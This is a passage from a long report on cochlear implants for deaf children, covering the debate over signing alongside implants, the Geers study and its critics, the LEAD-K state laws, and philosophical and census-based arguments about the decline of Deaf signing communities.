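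The association set conditions rather than simply surrendering, as the Dutch Deaf organisations did. Unlike in the Netherlands, there is no sign that surgeons or the government had agreed to them. At the 2001 conference, the moderator asked for questions about the association's position, and there were none. One speaker had read only the 1991 paper. The moderator endorsed parents' right to choose, which the association had conceded, but did not mention its conditions.

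### Opposition to the new line

Mitchiner and Sass-Lehrer wrote in 2011 that the strong reaction of the early 1990s had lessened but considerable controversy remained. More Deaf parents were choosing implants for their children, though this choice was still uncommon.

Some Deaf activists preferred the old position. In June 2009 Audism Free America, which campaigns against prejudice toward deaf people ("audism"), posted the 1991 paper online "for historical purposes" (*NAD's 1991 position statement on Cochlear Implants*, 2009), alongside a petition asking the FDA for an independent investigation of the long-term effects of implants on infants and young people. This request was milder than the 1991 demands and close to the association's 2000 call for research independent of manufacturers.

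The group also picketed national meetings about hearing technology and spoken language, and the association's president joined one of its demonstrations in 2011. Sorkin, who runs an alliance that promotes implants, reports this with dismay. When she got her own implant in 1992, people told her she was denying her deafness. At the time of the demonstration, the president said that all deaf children should grow up learning American Sign Language. Sorkin considers this message confusing for parents, but it is consistent with the 2000 paper, which recommended signing for children with implants too. The association had accepted the device while pushing harder for sign language. Teachers College's *Cutting Through the Noise*, an article from 2012, accurately describes it as having "yet to fully endorse" implants.

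Sorkin partly blames Deaf opposition for the low use of implants in the United States, where about half of eligible children had one, compared with about 90% in Britain and the Flemish part of Belgium. She also lists six other causes, including poor insurance payments and doctors who know little about implants, and doesn't try to separate the effect of each cause.

By then each side was accusing the other of misinforming parents. Sorkin cites a survey that asked 148 parents of young children with implants about the public workers who advise families after a diagnosis. Two-thirds of the parents thought the information about ways of communicating was at least somewhat biased, and 57% said the bias was towards signing. The association's later paper, *Implications of Language Deprivation*, made the opposite charge, that medical professionals often misguide families. Both charges may be true,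 since parents hear from different people in the clinic and at home.

Bahan doubted that anybody could give neutral advice, and spoke of a "myth of neutrality" because professionals convey their own views even when they try not to. US officials faced a similar problem in 2010, when Sorkin's alliance and other groups asked the Department of Education to have all parents of severely and profoundly deaf children told about implants. The officials issued nothing because they feared seeming to favour one way of communicating. The dispute over what parents need to hear has outlasted the one over who decides. In its 2026 principles on gene therapy, the National Association of the Deaf insists that informed choice "requires full context".

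## Sign language for implanted children: the evidence and the state laws

After 2000, the main American argument shifted from whether to implant deaf children to whether implanted children should also sign. The National Association of the Deaf had accepted the operation and wanted families to keep signing, but many clinics advised against signing. Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues (2014), in *Ensuring language acquisition for deaf children*, report that professionals often told hearing parents that their child would learn to speak best without sign language, and that signing was a last resort.

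Research should be able to settle whether signing helps implanted children learn spoken language, hinders them, or makes little difference. Researchers still disagree, mainly because families don't choose at random whether to sign.

### How much spoken language children gain

The best-known American study of spoken language after implantation began in 2002. In *Spoken language development in children following cochlear implantation*, Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 children at six US centres for three years, all of whom had received an implant before the age of five. The researchers tested how well these children, and 97 hearing children of similar ages, understood and used speech.

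The implanted children gained 10.4 points a year in comprehension, compared with the 5.4 predicted from their scores before surgery. In expression they gained 8.4 points a year, compared with a predicted 5.8. Children implanted earlier improved faster, by about one extra point a year for each year earlier they had surgery. But after three years the average implanted child was still behind hearing children.

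The study had no group of deaf children without implants, so its estimate of the benefit depends on an accurate forecast of how the implanted children would have done without them. It also measured only spoken language, so a child fluent in ASL and a child with no language could get the same score. Still, it found large gains and supplied much of the evidence on language that had been missing in 1990.

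Results still vary widely. *Forecasting Spoken Language Development in Children With Cochlear Implants* (2025) covers 278 children in Chicago, Hong Kong and Melbourne, whose progress the researchers tried to predict from brain scans taken before surgery. On the test used in Chicago, the average score of children learning English rose from 75 to 292 in three years, but the standard deviation at the end was 129, so many children were far from the average. The Melbourne team used scores that compare each child with hearing children of the same age, whose average is 100. The average for the implanted children rose from 74 to 85 in two years, then fell to 70 in the third. They had not necessarily lost any language, because this kind of score falls whenever a child learns more slowly than hearing children do.

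Up to a third of implanted children have persistent delays, according to *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Phonetic and Phonological Development* (2025). A Swedish study, *Temporal Auditory Resolution, Timed Motor Responses to Auditory Cues, and Phonological Processing* (2026), asked children to repeat made-up words, which tests how well they take in and remember unfamiliar speech sounds. The implanted children were at least eight years old and had received their first implant almost eight years earlier on average. Most got fewer consonants right than hearing five- and six-year-olds had in earlier research.

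Some reasons for the variation are physical, such as a malformed inner ear or the amount of hearing the child had before surgery. Others involve the family. In Niparko's study, children improved faster if their parents were better off and interacted with them well. Mueller and Adkins pooled 40 studies in *Social Determinants of Health and Language and Academic Outcomes* (2024) and found a moderate-to-strong link between parents' education and how well implanted children express themselves.

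Families also decide who gets studied. *Teenagers and Young Adults with Cochlear Implants* (2025) reports on 50 of the 109 young people invited, all of whom had received implants before the age of two and a half and had followed a standard school curriculum. The 50 who took part had highly educated parents, and all but one communicated in spoken language. Their results show what an implant can achieve in favourable conditions, but not what a typical family should expect.

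### The Geers study

Ann Geers, who had reviewed the first American results in 1992, led the study that critics of signing now cite most, *Early sign language exposure and cochlear implantation benefits* (Geers, Mitchell and colleagues, *Pediatrics*, 2017). She and her colleagues grouped 97 children from the same national research project as Niparko's by how long their parents had signed with them. Thirty-five children had no early exposure to signing, 26 had it for up to a year after the implant, and 36 had it for three years or more (Costa, Ulbricht and colleagues, *Spoken language development in children with cochlear implants exposed to Sign Language*, 2025).

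More than 70% of the children who had never signed (about 25 of 35) reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39% of those who had signed longest (about 14 of 36). Adults who transcribed recordings of the children's speech understood an average of 70% of it if the child had not signed and 51% if the child had. The groups read equally well in the first years of school, but by the end of elementary school the children who had not signed read better than the long-term signers. The study concluded that parents gained no advantage from signing before or after the implant. Gallaudet University's Center for Deaf Health Equity reprints the study's abstract under the heading "Concerns with data analysis and interpretation".

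Geers thought that parents who signed a lot might be giving their children too little practice in listening. She said of the theory that early signing gives speech a head start, "It just didn't come out that way in practice." Samuels (2017) reported on the dispute for *Education Week* in *Fierce Debate Over Sign-Language Use by Some Deaf Students*, a month after publication. By then, *Pediatrics* had published a flurry of critical responses and parents were arguing on social media.

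The 70% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 84% of hearing children would also count as age-appropriate, which meant scoring no more than one standard deviation below the hearing average. In *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech*, Hall, Hall and Caselli (2019) point out that in the first round of tests, at ages five to eight, 49% of the children who had never signed scored below that cutoff. By the second round, at ages nine to twelve, that group's scores did not differ significantly from the hearing average. Hall and colleagues argue that a small study can easily miss a real difference, and that a child should not have to wait until age nine or later to be fluent in a first language.

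### Does signing hold back speech, or follow from poor speech?

About 25 scientists, Deaf and hearing, replied to the study. Many had argued for sign language before, though their objections don't depend on that. Martin, Napoli and Smith (2017), in *Methodological Concerns Suspend Interpretations*, proposed that the study might have reversed cause and effect. A family can stop signing if the implant works well, but keeps signing or begins to if it works badly. The long-term signers will then speak worse than the others even if signing has no effect on speech.

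Carol Katarsky, a mother in Philadelphia, told Samuels that she had started learning to sign, but her son stopped signing a few months after his implants were switched on, so she stopped too. Parents in an Australian study, *Communication, Psychosocial, and Educational Outcomes of Children with Cochlear Implants*, had mostly expected that their children would not need signs, but between 20% and 30% of the children ended up using some. Of the 27 parents interviewed, 19 signed to some extent.

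Martin and colleagues also compared the families before surgery. The study had reported no significant differences, but with groups this small even a large difference can fail to reach significance. The groups differed in mothers' education (69% against 50% on the study's measure) and in the share of families earning under $50,000 (32% against 43%). The children who went on signing had also heard much less at the start. The study left out another 40 eligible children because they lacked follow-up data, and families whose child was doing badly may have been the most likely to stop attending.

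This explanation fits the long-term signers better than the 26 children whose parents stopped signing. Hall and colleagues report that, by the end of elementary school, these 26 scored significantly lower in English than the children who never signed. If their families had given up signing because speech was going well, they should have done at least as well. Family background might explain the gap, or signing may have harmed these children's English. The result also fits badly with Geers's remark to Samuels that short-term signing did not seem harmful.

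The critics' other main objection was about what counted as signing. A family qualified if parents reported on a questionnaire that signs made up at least 10% of their communication with the child. The study grouped ASL with signed codes for English, which were invented to represent English words on the hands and have no grammar of their own. It did not test how well parents or children signed. In a letter published alongside the one by Martin and colleagues, Naomi Caselli, Wyatte Hall and Diane Lillo-Martin wrote that nobody would argue that such conditions were enough for a child to thrive.

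Geers replied that she had wanted to meet parents where they were, and that advocates had claimed that any signing helped. She had a point, because a hearing couple with a newly diagnosed baby will sign badly for at least the first year, and the study describes families like theirs. But Geers did not study what would happen if the child had fluent signers around, which is what interests her critics. Her results therefore count against telling parents that a few signs will improve a child's speech, but they provide little evidence about whether a child should learn ASL.

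Researchers can't assign languages to families, so a randomised trial can't settle this. A third letter in *Pediatrics* proposed instead recording how much ASL each child saw during a fixed early period, testing how well the child learned it, and comparing later results whatever the family did afterwards. A family that stopped signing because the implant worked would then stay in the signing group.

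### Children who signed from birth

Implanted children of Deaf parents avoid much of the problem, because their parents sign with them whether or not the implant works. *Spoken English Language Development in Native Signing Children With Cochlear Implants* (Davidson, Lillo-Martin and Chen Pichler, 2013) compared five such children with 20 hearing children of Deaf parents, who also signed at home and spoke fluent English. The two groups' speech and language skills were indistinguishable, according to the review *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness*.

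An Iranian study by Hassanzadeh (2012) compared seven implanted children of deaf parents with seven implanted children of hearing parents who did not sign. The signers did better on tests of hearing, clear speech and repeating sentences.

This evidence comes from twelve children in all. Deaf parents who choose an implant for their child are unusual, and were more so when these children were small, so they may be especially committed to making it work. Children who inherit deafness may also be less likely to have the nerve damage and malformations that make implants fail. But the results are hard to reconcile with the belief that signing itself prevents speech. If it did, children who had signed all their lives should have been the worst affected.

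That belief rested partly on a theory that signing speeds up the takeover of a deaf child's hearing cortex by the other senses. *How does visual language affect crossmodal plasticity and cochlear implant success?* (2013) found "no persuasive grounds" for this theory. People who have signed for longer have usually also been deaf for longer and learned language later, and either could explain poor results with an implant.

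The evidence on hearing parents who sign is thinner. Delcenserie, Genesee and Champoux (2024), in *Exposure to sign language prior and after cochlear implantation*, studied implanted children whose hearing parents had signed with them early on, some only until the implant. Their spoken language did not differ significantly from that of hearing children of the same age. This is encouraging, but the study tested only 40 children, aged five to seven, and tested them once, so it can't show that signing "increases" their skills, as its title says. The implanted children had also received their devices between the ages of two and a half and five, so they had gone without sound far longer than a child implanted at nine months. Medical Xpress (2024) reported Delcenserie's advice that parents should sign even if they plan an implant, so that the child isn't without any language until then.

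Earlier studies have had mixed results. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* (2024) describes one in which 66 children taught in both speech and sign understood more spoken words than 81 taught only in speech. The advantage appeared only among children implanted before the age of five. In another, children who used speech alone were easier to understand, but those who also signed were better at finding words quickly.

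### Reviews that disagree

Reviewers disagree about the effects of signing, even when they read some of the same papers. In 2016, Fitzpatrick and Hamel reviewed eleven studies in *Sign Language and Spoken Language for Children With Hearing Loss* and judged the evidence insufficient and of poor quality. Hall and colleagues, who are sympathetic to signing, agreed with that judgment. In 2025, Jarollahi, Fallahnezhad and Aslibeigi reviewed six studies with 259 children in *The Effect of Sign Language* and concluded that signing benefited language development. The same year, Costa and colleagues reviewed seven studies with 373 children and concluded that nobody could yet say whether signing helped or harmed speech.

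Costa and colleagues are closer to the evidence. Of the six studies that Jarollahi and colleagues reviewed, only the two small ones, by Delcenserie and Hassanzadeh, favoured signing. They classed the largest, by Geers, as "mixed" because of its design. They rated all six as high quality, although each has some form of the selection problem. Two of the others report on Australian children who either signed and spoke or only spoke. Hall and colleagues read both as favouring speech alone, but Jarollahi and colleagues stress that one found no significant difference and that the difference in the other disappeared after adjustment for the children's circumstances.

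Most of these studies are also about speech, while the strongest claims for signing are about thinking, schooling and mental health in later life. The British Deaf Association (2025), which campaigns for sign language, concedes that the later benefits of early signing are hard to show. Researchers rarely record whether the deaf adults they study grew up with sign, with speech alone, or without enough of either.

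The evidence suggests that signing doesn't seriously harm implanted children, at least when the people around them sign well. It doesn't show that the signing most hearing parents can manage improves a child's speech. The strongest argument for signing with an implanted child is therefore that the implant may not help the child enough.

### The argument for both languages

Tom Humphries, Donna Jo Napoli and their co-authors, a group of linguists, Deaf scholars and a paediatrician, also argue for sign language mainly as insurance. In *Bilingualism*, Humphries, Kushalnagar and colleagues (2014) propose that every deaf child learn a sign language along with a spoken one before, during and after implantation. They argue that results vary too much and are too hard to predict to risk the sensitive period for language on one device. With this approach, a child would have two languages if the implant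 works and would still have sign language if it fails.

They add several reasons why even a successful implant leaves gaps. Children take it off to sleep and to play some sports, and it can break down. Tests in a soundproof booth overstate how well it works, because users seem to make use of only four to seven channels of frequency information however many electrodes they have, too few to follow speech well in noise. Listening takes effort, and tired children lose track in class. One woman with an implant recalled that even in her family, which tried hard to include her, her sister would quietly summarise the conversation for her at dinner.

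Humphries and colleagues also distinguish training from acquiring a language. A therapist can teach a child to tell "pat" from "bat", but children acquire a language by living among people who use it with them. Many programmes after surgery concentrate on training and assume that language will follow.

Some of their supporting arguments are weaker. They say that skill in one language carries over to the other, which is plausible, but the reading studies they cite are correlational. They also claim that some children learn better visually and others by ear, an idea that psychologists have tested and mostly failed to support. Their claim that almost all deaf children could see fluent signing "with ease" is much too optimistic. Even in Sweden, where lessons are free, most parents use only a small part of the hours offered. American parents usually have to find and pay for lessons themselves.

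In *Global regulatory review needed for cochlear implants*, much the same group called for the FDA to lead a review of the device because the trials behind its 1990 approval had not tested language. A regulator that accepted this reasoning would have to judge implants by whether children become fluent in a language, and manufacturers would have to follow those children for years. The FDA instead lowered the minimum age again in 2020.

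Hall and colleagues have a similar aim, which they call global language proficiency. They want a child to master at least one language, and they consider which one less important. This goal is easier for opponents to accept than a demand for ASL, and it became the basis of the state laws.

### The argument for speech first

Advocates of listening and spoken language, among them the Alexander Graham Bell Association (AG Bell), argue that an implant gives a child only the chance to learn speech, and that the child also needs to hear a lot of it from people talking to them about things they care about. In *Should all deaf children learn a sign language?*, a 2015 debate in *Pediatrics*, the speech-first side held that strong spoken language depends on this kind of intensive exposure. Napoli and Niparko both contributed to the debate.

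Hearing parents can provide spoken language from the first day. According to *The Debate That Never Ends*, a Hearing Health & Technology Matters blog post that praises the Geers study, these parents would need years to learn to sign well, so their children would see poor models of the language in the early years. Geers added that parents naturally want their child to grow up with their language and join their society, and thought that most implanted children could do so if they started early enough.

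The point about parents is right, and it's the one advocates of signing most often pass over. Niparko's finding on interaction between parents and children also suggests that conversation matters a great deal, and parents may converse less if they have to search for the right sign. But the advice to put off signing assumes that the implant will work. Peter Hauser, a deaf neuropsychologist, told Samuels that by the time professionals suggest signing to a child who is not learning to talk, "it is often too late". His warning applies to a minority of implanted children, perhaps a third if we count those with persistent delay.

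One mother in Samuels's report signed with her daughter Grace until the girl received an implant at eleven months, and did not regret it. Grace, one of the children in Geers's study, then went to a school that immersed her in speech. At fifteen she spoke and read at least as well as her hearing classmates. She said she hoped the article would not persuade parents to stop signing with their children.

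### The LEAD-K laws

Deaf campaigners took this argument to state legislatures. Language Equality and Acquisition for Deaf Kids (LEAD-K) is a national campaign for state laws meant to ensure that deaf children have a language by the time they start kindergarten, at about five. California passed the first such law in 2015. The laws require the state to publish language milestones so that parents can see whether their child is on track, and most also require it to collect results. They do not tell parents whether to choose an implant or which language to use.

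Michigan's law, Public Act 256 of December 2022, covers every deaf or hard-of-hearing child aged five or under, with or without an implant. The Michigan Department of Education must give parents a guide to the milestones and tools for following their child's progress. It must also choose assessments for school districts and the state school for the deaf to use, and report every year on how these children's language and literacy compare with those of their peers. Missouri passed its law in 2023, and its milestones cover both ASL and English. Parents may use either or both, according to Early Connections, the state's early childhood website.

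These duties are modest. The Michigan law would have shown early that Lee Larson's two sons were making no progress at their speech-only school, but none of the duties listed by the Michigan Department of Education would have created a place for them in a signing class.

Even so, the campaign met opposition, and the best-organised came from ASHA, the speech therapists' and audiologists' association. ASHA's *Language Equality and Acquisition for Deaf Kids (LEAD-K) State Legislation Talking Points* objects to bills that promote one language over another, and to state committees that impose costly assessments and duplicate federal requirements. ASHA also gave its members a ready-made opinion article against the bills to send to their local newspapers.

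AG Bell had long opposed the LEAD-K campaign's approach, but in October 2018 five representatives from each side met and agreed to work together on language and literacy. AudiologyOnline published the announcement as *AG Bell and LEAD-K Reach Historic Agreement* (2018). The two sides produced a joint model bill that supports children whether they learn through ASL, spoken English or both. Neither side had to concede that the other was right about signing, because they agreed on what to measure and left the choice of language to parents.

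ASHA then wrote its own version of the joint bill, which put more emphasis on parents' right to choose. The ASHA text keeps the guide for parents, but the state need only ask experts for advice "as appropriate", and the milestones must match the instrument the state already uses to meet federal requirements. These changes would probably make a law cheaper to run. They would also weaken the influence of Deaf people, who could expect seats on an advisory committee but might not be among the experts an education department chose to consult.

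After the agreement, the bills remained hard to pass and the bad feeling continued. By August 2019 twelve states had laws based on the campaign's model, and attempts in nine others, including New York and Massachusetts, had failed, according to DeafVee (2020), a Deaf blog. The post also attacked AG Bell for adopting "auditory deprivation" as a buzzword, and the two sides were soon quarrelling again over which kind of deprivation parents should fear. By the time Michigan passed its law, at least 20 other states had some form of one, according to WKAR's *Deaf language learning law among those taking effect this year* (2023). Adding Michigan and Missouri brings the total to at least 22, and it may be higher now. Illinois legislators introduced a similar bill (*Illinois House Bill HB1783*) in January 2025. "Some form" covers both strong and weak versions, so the number of laws overstates how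 much of the original proposal legislators accepted.

No state appears to have shown that its law improved children's language. Michigan's timetable helps to explain why. Its advisory committee was due to form in January 2025, and assessments were due to begin that autumn. The State of Michigan's *LEAD-K Annual Reports* page describes 2025 as a year of research, planning and early work. The law requires the first comparison with other children by 1 July 2026, after less than one school year of testing. Even a good result would be hard to interpret without figures from before the law.

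The yearly reports could still be useful to researchers. Geers and her critics were arguing about children whose ASL nobody had tested. If states that set milestones in ASL and English test the same children in both every year, they will be able to see how many have a full language, signed or spoken, and whether the children who sign well fall behind in speech.

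## Fewer signers: the argument over cultural survival

The American laws aim for each deaf child to acquire a language, signed or spoken. A state could meet that goal and still end up with hardly any signers. Deaf critics had worried about this from the start. The National Association of the Deaf stopped pressing the point in 2000, but philosophers went on arguing about whether a government may help end a culture. Robert Sparrow and Neil Levy, who answered each other's arguments, both thought that implants threatened Deaf culture but disagreed about how much that mattered.

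### The Babel fish

In *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow borrows the Babel fish from Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which lets anyone who puts it in their ear understand every language. Sparrow asks the reader to imagine belonging to a small people whom the majority once imprisoned and tortured for using their own language. Members of this group are proud of their culture, but they find it harder to finish school or get a job, partly because of discrimination and partly because everybody around them speaks another language. Officials and doctors then decide to give every young child in the group a Babel fish.

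The children can now speak the majority language without difficulty, and nothing stops them from learning their parents' language as well. But fewer of them will use it as adults or teach it to their own children, so the community is much smaller within two generations. It then has less to offer its members, which gives the next generation more reason to leave. Sparrow calls the result ethnocide, meaning the destruction of a people's culture, though nobody has died and the officials meant well. He also finds the policy disrespectful, because it alters the bodies of the smaller group's children to solve a problem that comes from the other group being larger and more powerful.

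Sparrow is hearing, and presents this as a reconstruction of what Deaf critics might mean rather than as advocacy. One of the three differences he names between the Babel fish and the implant is that implants work far less well, so a child may end up with neither good speech nor good signing. This strengthens the case against implants, but only until the devices improve. Sparrow also noticed that poor devices had calmed the dispute, because implanted people who still needed to sign stayed in the Deaf community. He expected this to change as implants got better, and the decline of signing in Swedish homes fits that expectation.

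Deafness is also arguably a defect of the ear, unlike speaking a minority language. Sparrow asks why this difference should matter morally. If it matters because deafness makes lives worse, many Deaf people can reply that their lives are good. That reply answers the claim that a Deaf life must be a bad one, but parents choosing for a baby can still reasonably care about how deaf people fare on average.

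The third difference is that most deaf children have hearing parents, so an implant usually brings the child into the family's culture, not out of it. Sparrow accepts this, but points out that hearing culture is in no danger if hearing parents raise signing children, whereas Deaf culture will probably die out over several generations if they all choose implants.

### What a government may do

Sparrow had already considered the practical consequences in *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), where he imagined a "bionic ear" that gives perfect hearing. On what he calls the liberal account, a culture is good to the extent that it gives its members a wide range of choices. That would mean every deaf child should have a bionic ear, and refusing one might even count as child abuse. On the communitarian account, people can judge which choices are worth having only by the values of their own culture, so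 Deaf and hearing parents may reasonably disagree. Sparrow would let each family decide, so Deaf parents could refuse even a perfect device.

But if parents decide, and most are hearing, Deaf culture still disappears. Sparrow therefore objected to the research rather than the surgery. He argued that a multicultural government should stay as neutral as it can between its cultures, and that paying for a device intended to move children from one culture to another isn't neutral. He concluded that there was a case against publicly funding research into implants for early-deafened children, though other considerations might outweigh it. He exempted research into implants for people who lose their hearing later, and saw a weaker case for banning private research too.

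Levy (2007), in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?*, replied that parents have a greater claim than anybody else to choose their child's culture, so a government needs a very good reason to deny hearing parents the means of doing so. Sparrow had anticipated this objection and argued that parents have a weaker claim to have a government develop a device than to stop it taking away one that already exists. The distinction is sound, but a government that funds research into most childhood conditions and excludes this one on principle is hardly neutral either.

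Levy had made a more basic argument in *Reconsidering Cochlear Implants* (2002). He distinguished three objections to implants: that deafness is not a disability, that treating it tells Deaf people they are worth less, and that implants will end a culture which is valuable in itself. He gave the first two some support but thought the case depended on the third. A culture has instrumental value because of what it does for its members, and intrinsic value if it is good even apart from that. *Bioethics and medical/legal considerations on cochlear implants in children* (Miziara, Miziara and colleagues, 2015) reports that Levy concluded there is nothing wrong with letting Deaf culture die out if it has only instrumental value, but that people should preserve it if it has intrinsic value. Even then, Levy argued, a ban on implants would put the burden on hearing families who owe Deaf culture no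 more than everybody owes cultures in general.

In 2007 Levy wrote that the end of Deaf culture would be "sad" but not "tragic", because the children who might have joined it would have wider choices elsewhere. This leaves out the people who are already members. If a culture is valuable because of what it does for its members, its decline harms those who still depend on it, as in Sparrow's story. That harm doesn't justify keeping an implant from a child, but it gives a government a reason to pay for signing schools, interpreters and meeting places. Levy's argument doesn't rule this out, and taxation would spread the burden over everybody instead of putting it on a few families.

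The practical difference between Sparrow and Levy is therefore fairly small. Neither would let a government forbid hearing parents to choose an implant, but Sparrow would withhold research money and Levy would not. Levy is also less willing to defend Deaf parents, because he thinks deafness narrows a child's future too much for parents to have a right to choose it, as when a couple deliberately conceive a deaf child. He doesn't call for compulsory surgery, though. By the time he wrote *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow thought so many parents were choosing implants that the matter was mostly settled in practice.

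### Johnston's forecast

The linguist Trevor Johnston predicted in 2004 that Australia's Deaf community could disappear in half a lifetime, according to van Steenwyk's *Going, going, but not gone*. In *W(h)ither the deaf community?*, Johnston (2006) based the argument on school enrolments, the census and newborn hearing tests, which indicated that severe and profound deafness in children was rarer than people had assumed. He named better medical care, mainstream schooling, implants and genetics as factors, and urged linguists to record Auslan (Australian Sign Language) promptly. In *Comments on 'W(h)ither the deaf community?'*, Hyde (2006) agreed that fewer children were being born deaf, but doubted that the fall would be as rapid as Johnston feared or have the effects he predicted.

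Census figures since then seem to show that Johnston was wrong. Deaf Connect's *Auslan User Statistics* (2022) reports that the number of people using Auslan at home rose from 5,306 in 2001 to 16,242 in 2021. The 2021 form was the first to give Auslan as an example of a language people might write in, which probably explains part of the increase. It can't explain all of it, because the number had already nearly doubled by 2016, to about 10,100, based on the 60.6% growth since then reported in Deaf Children Australia's *Auslan in Australia*.

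But Johnston was counting deaf signers, while the census counts everyone who signs at home, including the hearing children of Deaf adults. Auslan Signbank's *The deaf community* estimates that there are only about 6,500 deaf signers, and more than twice as many users including hearing people. Johnston thought the number of deaf signers had peaked at about 6,500 in the early 1980s and begun to fall in the mid-1990s, according to a summary by the Endangered Languages Project. The number of hearing users can grow even as the number of deaf signers falls. Auslan has become a popular school subject, with 31,355 pupils taking it in Victoria's government schools in 2020, according to The City Journal.

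It is too early to judge the forecast, because half a lifetime from 2004 runs to about the 2040s. The next census figure may not settle much. Deaf Australia (2026), which thinks 16,242 is too low, asked signers to make sure they wrote Auslan on the census form in August 2026, and this campaign could raise the count even if the number of signers has not grown.

In New Zealand, the number of people who sign has fallen much more among the young than the old. In *Assessing the Vitality of New Zealand Sign Language* (2017), McKee reports that the number of people who told the census they could hold a conversation in the language fell from 27,285 in 2001 to 20,235 in 2013, though the population grew. The fall was 44% among children under 15, 35% among people aged 15 to 29, and only 6% among those over 64. These figures include hearing people, and cuts to adult evening classes in 2008 may account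 for some of the drop. But school records also suggest a decline among the young. In 2014, about 60 deaf pupils in mainstream schools mainly used the sign language, about 100 mixed signs and speech, and 715 used only speech.

### Living in a shrinking community

Iceland shows how Sparrow's spiral can feel to the people in it. Hereditary deafness is uncommon there, the Deaf community has always been small, and implants have made it smaller. For *Deaf Identity Under Pressure* (2023), Diego and Hardonk interviewed three men and three women, aged 25 to 30, whose first language was Icelandic Sign Language.

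One man had only one possible friend at school, the other deaf child born in the same year. Another doubted that he and his friends would have chosen one another in a larger group. A third disliked everybody knowing his business. Five of the six had lived abroad, and those who had joined larger Deaf communities there mostly felt freer and happier. However, one man went home early from a Nordic youth festival because the others ignored him. One woman thought Deaf Icelanders might look to the hearing community out of boredom, since it "has much more to offer". She had no doubt that "sign language is dying out" and that "the culture is dying out".

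All six said they would not give a deaf child of their own an implant. Some also blamed the internet for keeping people at home, so they did not think implants alone were weakening the community. Six people, chosen because they identified as Deaf, can't show how fast the community is shrinking or what most deaf Icelanders think. But Levy's "sad but not tragic" does not account for harms like their loneliness.

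### New signers each year: a worked example

A simple calculation helps to separate the effect of the operation from the effect of what families do afterwards. Suppose that *B* children are born each year who are deaf enough for an implant. A share *u* of them get one, a share *s* of the implanted children grow up signing, and a share *t* of the others do. The number of new signers each year is then

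*B* × (*u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *t*)

About 300 Australian newborns a year are found to have some degree of deafness, according to *Deaf role-models for Deaf children in hearing families*. Many of them hear too well to need an implant, so assume that *B* is 100. Assume that 90% get implants, which is roughly the rate Sorkin gave for eligible children in Britain, and that 80% of the rest learn to sign.

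Under the first policy, clinics recommend speech and leave signing to families who seek it out. Hodge (2024), in *Understanding the access and inclusion experiences of deaf people who use Auslan*, cites a survey in which about a third of Australian children with implants used some form of signing, so *s* is one third. Under the second policy, the government offers every family free lessons and a signing preschool. Parents in Holmström's Swedish survey had such an offer, and 63 of 101 who had not signed before used at least some signs at home, so *s* is about 60%.

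| | Implanted children who sign | Other children who sign | New signers a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No implants | none implanted | 80 of 100 | 80 |
| Policy 1: signing left to families | 30 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 38 |
| Policy 2: lessons and preschools for all | 54 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 62 |

If each signer lives about 80 years, these rates would eventually lead to populations of about 6,400, 3,000 and 5,000 deaf signers, respectively. The first number is close to the usual estimate of 6,500, which gives the assumptions some support. The population would take about a lifetime to reach either of the other two.

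Discouraging surgery would add fewer signers than teaching families to sign. If it cut implant uptake from 90% to 70%, there would be about 47 new signers a year, nine more than before, while teaching would add 24. If implanted children were as likely to sign as other deaf children, uptake would not affect the number of signers, which would depend only on births and teaching.

The example makes the second policy look better than it should, because many of those Swedish families only mixed a few signs into their speech, and Swedish preschools with signing staff have been closing. It also leaves out children who learn to sign late. McKee interviewed ten members of a deaf youth group in New Zealand, aged 17 to 22, seven of whom had implants. Six had signed before they started school, stopped after getting an implant and entering a mainstream school, and taken it up again as teenagers. A child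 who relies on speech in primary school may therefore sign as a teenager, provided there are still signers to meet.

### Births, schools and implants

Implants probably did not start the decline in the number of deaf signers in Australia. If Johnston is right that the number peaked in the early 1980s, it stopped growing before implants were common in children, and implanted children were too young to have much effect on the adult community in the mid-1990s.

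Vaccination and genetics affect *B*, the number of deaf births. Rubella, a virus that can deafen a baby if the mother catches it during pregnancy, used to produce groups of deaf children, but immunisation has greatly reduced this. A definition of ethnocide based only on results would have to include rubella vaccination, which is absurd. Sparrow's case against research funding avoids this problem because it also depends on the implant's purpose. He did worry about genetic testing, which he expected to be a more serious threat than implants because parents who select against deafness don't risk having a child stranded between two cultures. Some Deaf people now have a similar fear about gene therapy.

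Signing communities can also shrink without medical intervention. On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where many hearing people once signed with their deaf neighbours, the deaf population began to age after 1860. *The historical demography of the Martha's Vineyard signing community* attributes the decline in hearing signers partly to deaf islanders' low rates of marriage and childbearing. The community had nearly disappeared by the time cochlear implants became available.

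Mainstream schooling lowers *s* and *t*, because a child who is the only deaf pupil in a school has nobody to sign with. New Zealand downsized its three residential schools for the deaf in the 1990s, and more than 90% of its deaf children now attend mainstream schools individually. In 2014 only 36 pupils in the country lived with deaf schoolmates. Norway has closed its state schools for the deaf, and almost all deaf children in Denmark go to local schools. Clubs have closed too. The hearing board of Sydney's Deaf Society shut the Stanmore Deaf club in 1993, when few implanted children were old enough to join it. One former member told van Steenwyk that "we felt like puppets".

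Implants and mainstreaming reinforce each other, because an implant makes an ordinary classroom look workable, and a signing school with few pupils is hard to keep open. The New Zealand teenagers received their implants and entered mainstream school at about the same age. Nobody appears to have measured how much each contributed to the decline. Implants probably matter most for today's youngest children, since they affect both the choice of school and the advice parents get. Parents in McKee's survey commonly reported that professionals had told them to stop signing after the operation.

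### What legal recognition has achieved

New Zealand made its sign language an official language in 2006, and Iceland's parliament recognised Icelandic Sign Language in 2011. Recognition brought gains. New Zealand's schools could offer the language as a subject from 2006. In 2014 the government set aside $11.4 million over four years to help signing pupils in mainstream schools, and in 2015 it created an advisory board with about $1 million a year to promote the language. A service now also teaches signing to the families of deaf children under six at home.

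But the 2006 law created no new practical rights, and a Human Rights Commission inquiry six years later still found barriers in preschool teaching, schools and public services. Iceland's law requires the state and local councils to support Deaf culture and sign language, but free interpreting is limited and nobody has a legal right to an interpreter at work. Iceland's sign language committee has warned that the Deaf community could die out. Australia recognised Auslan as a community language in 1987, but Hodge reports that planners in the national disability insurance scheme have been refusing or cutting money for Auslan tutors for families with deaf children.

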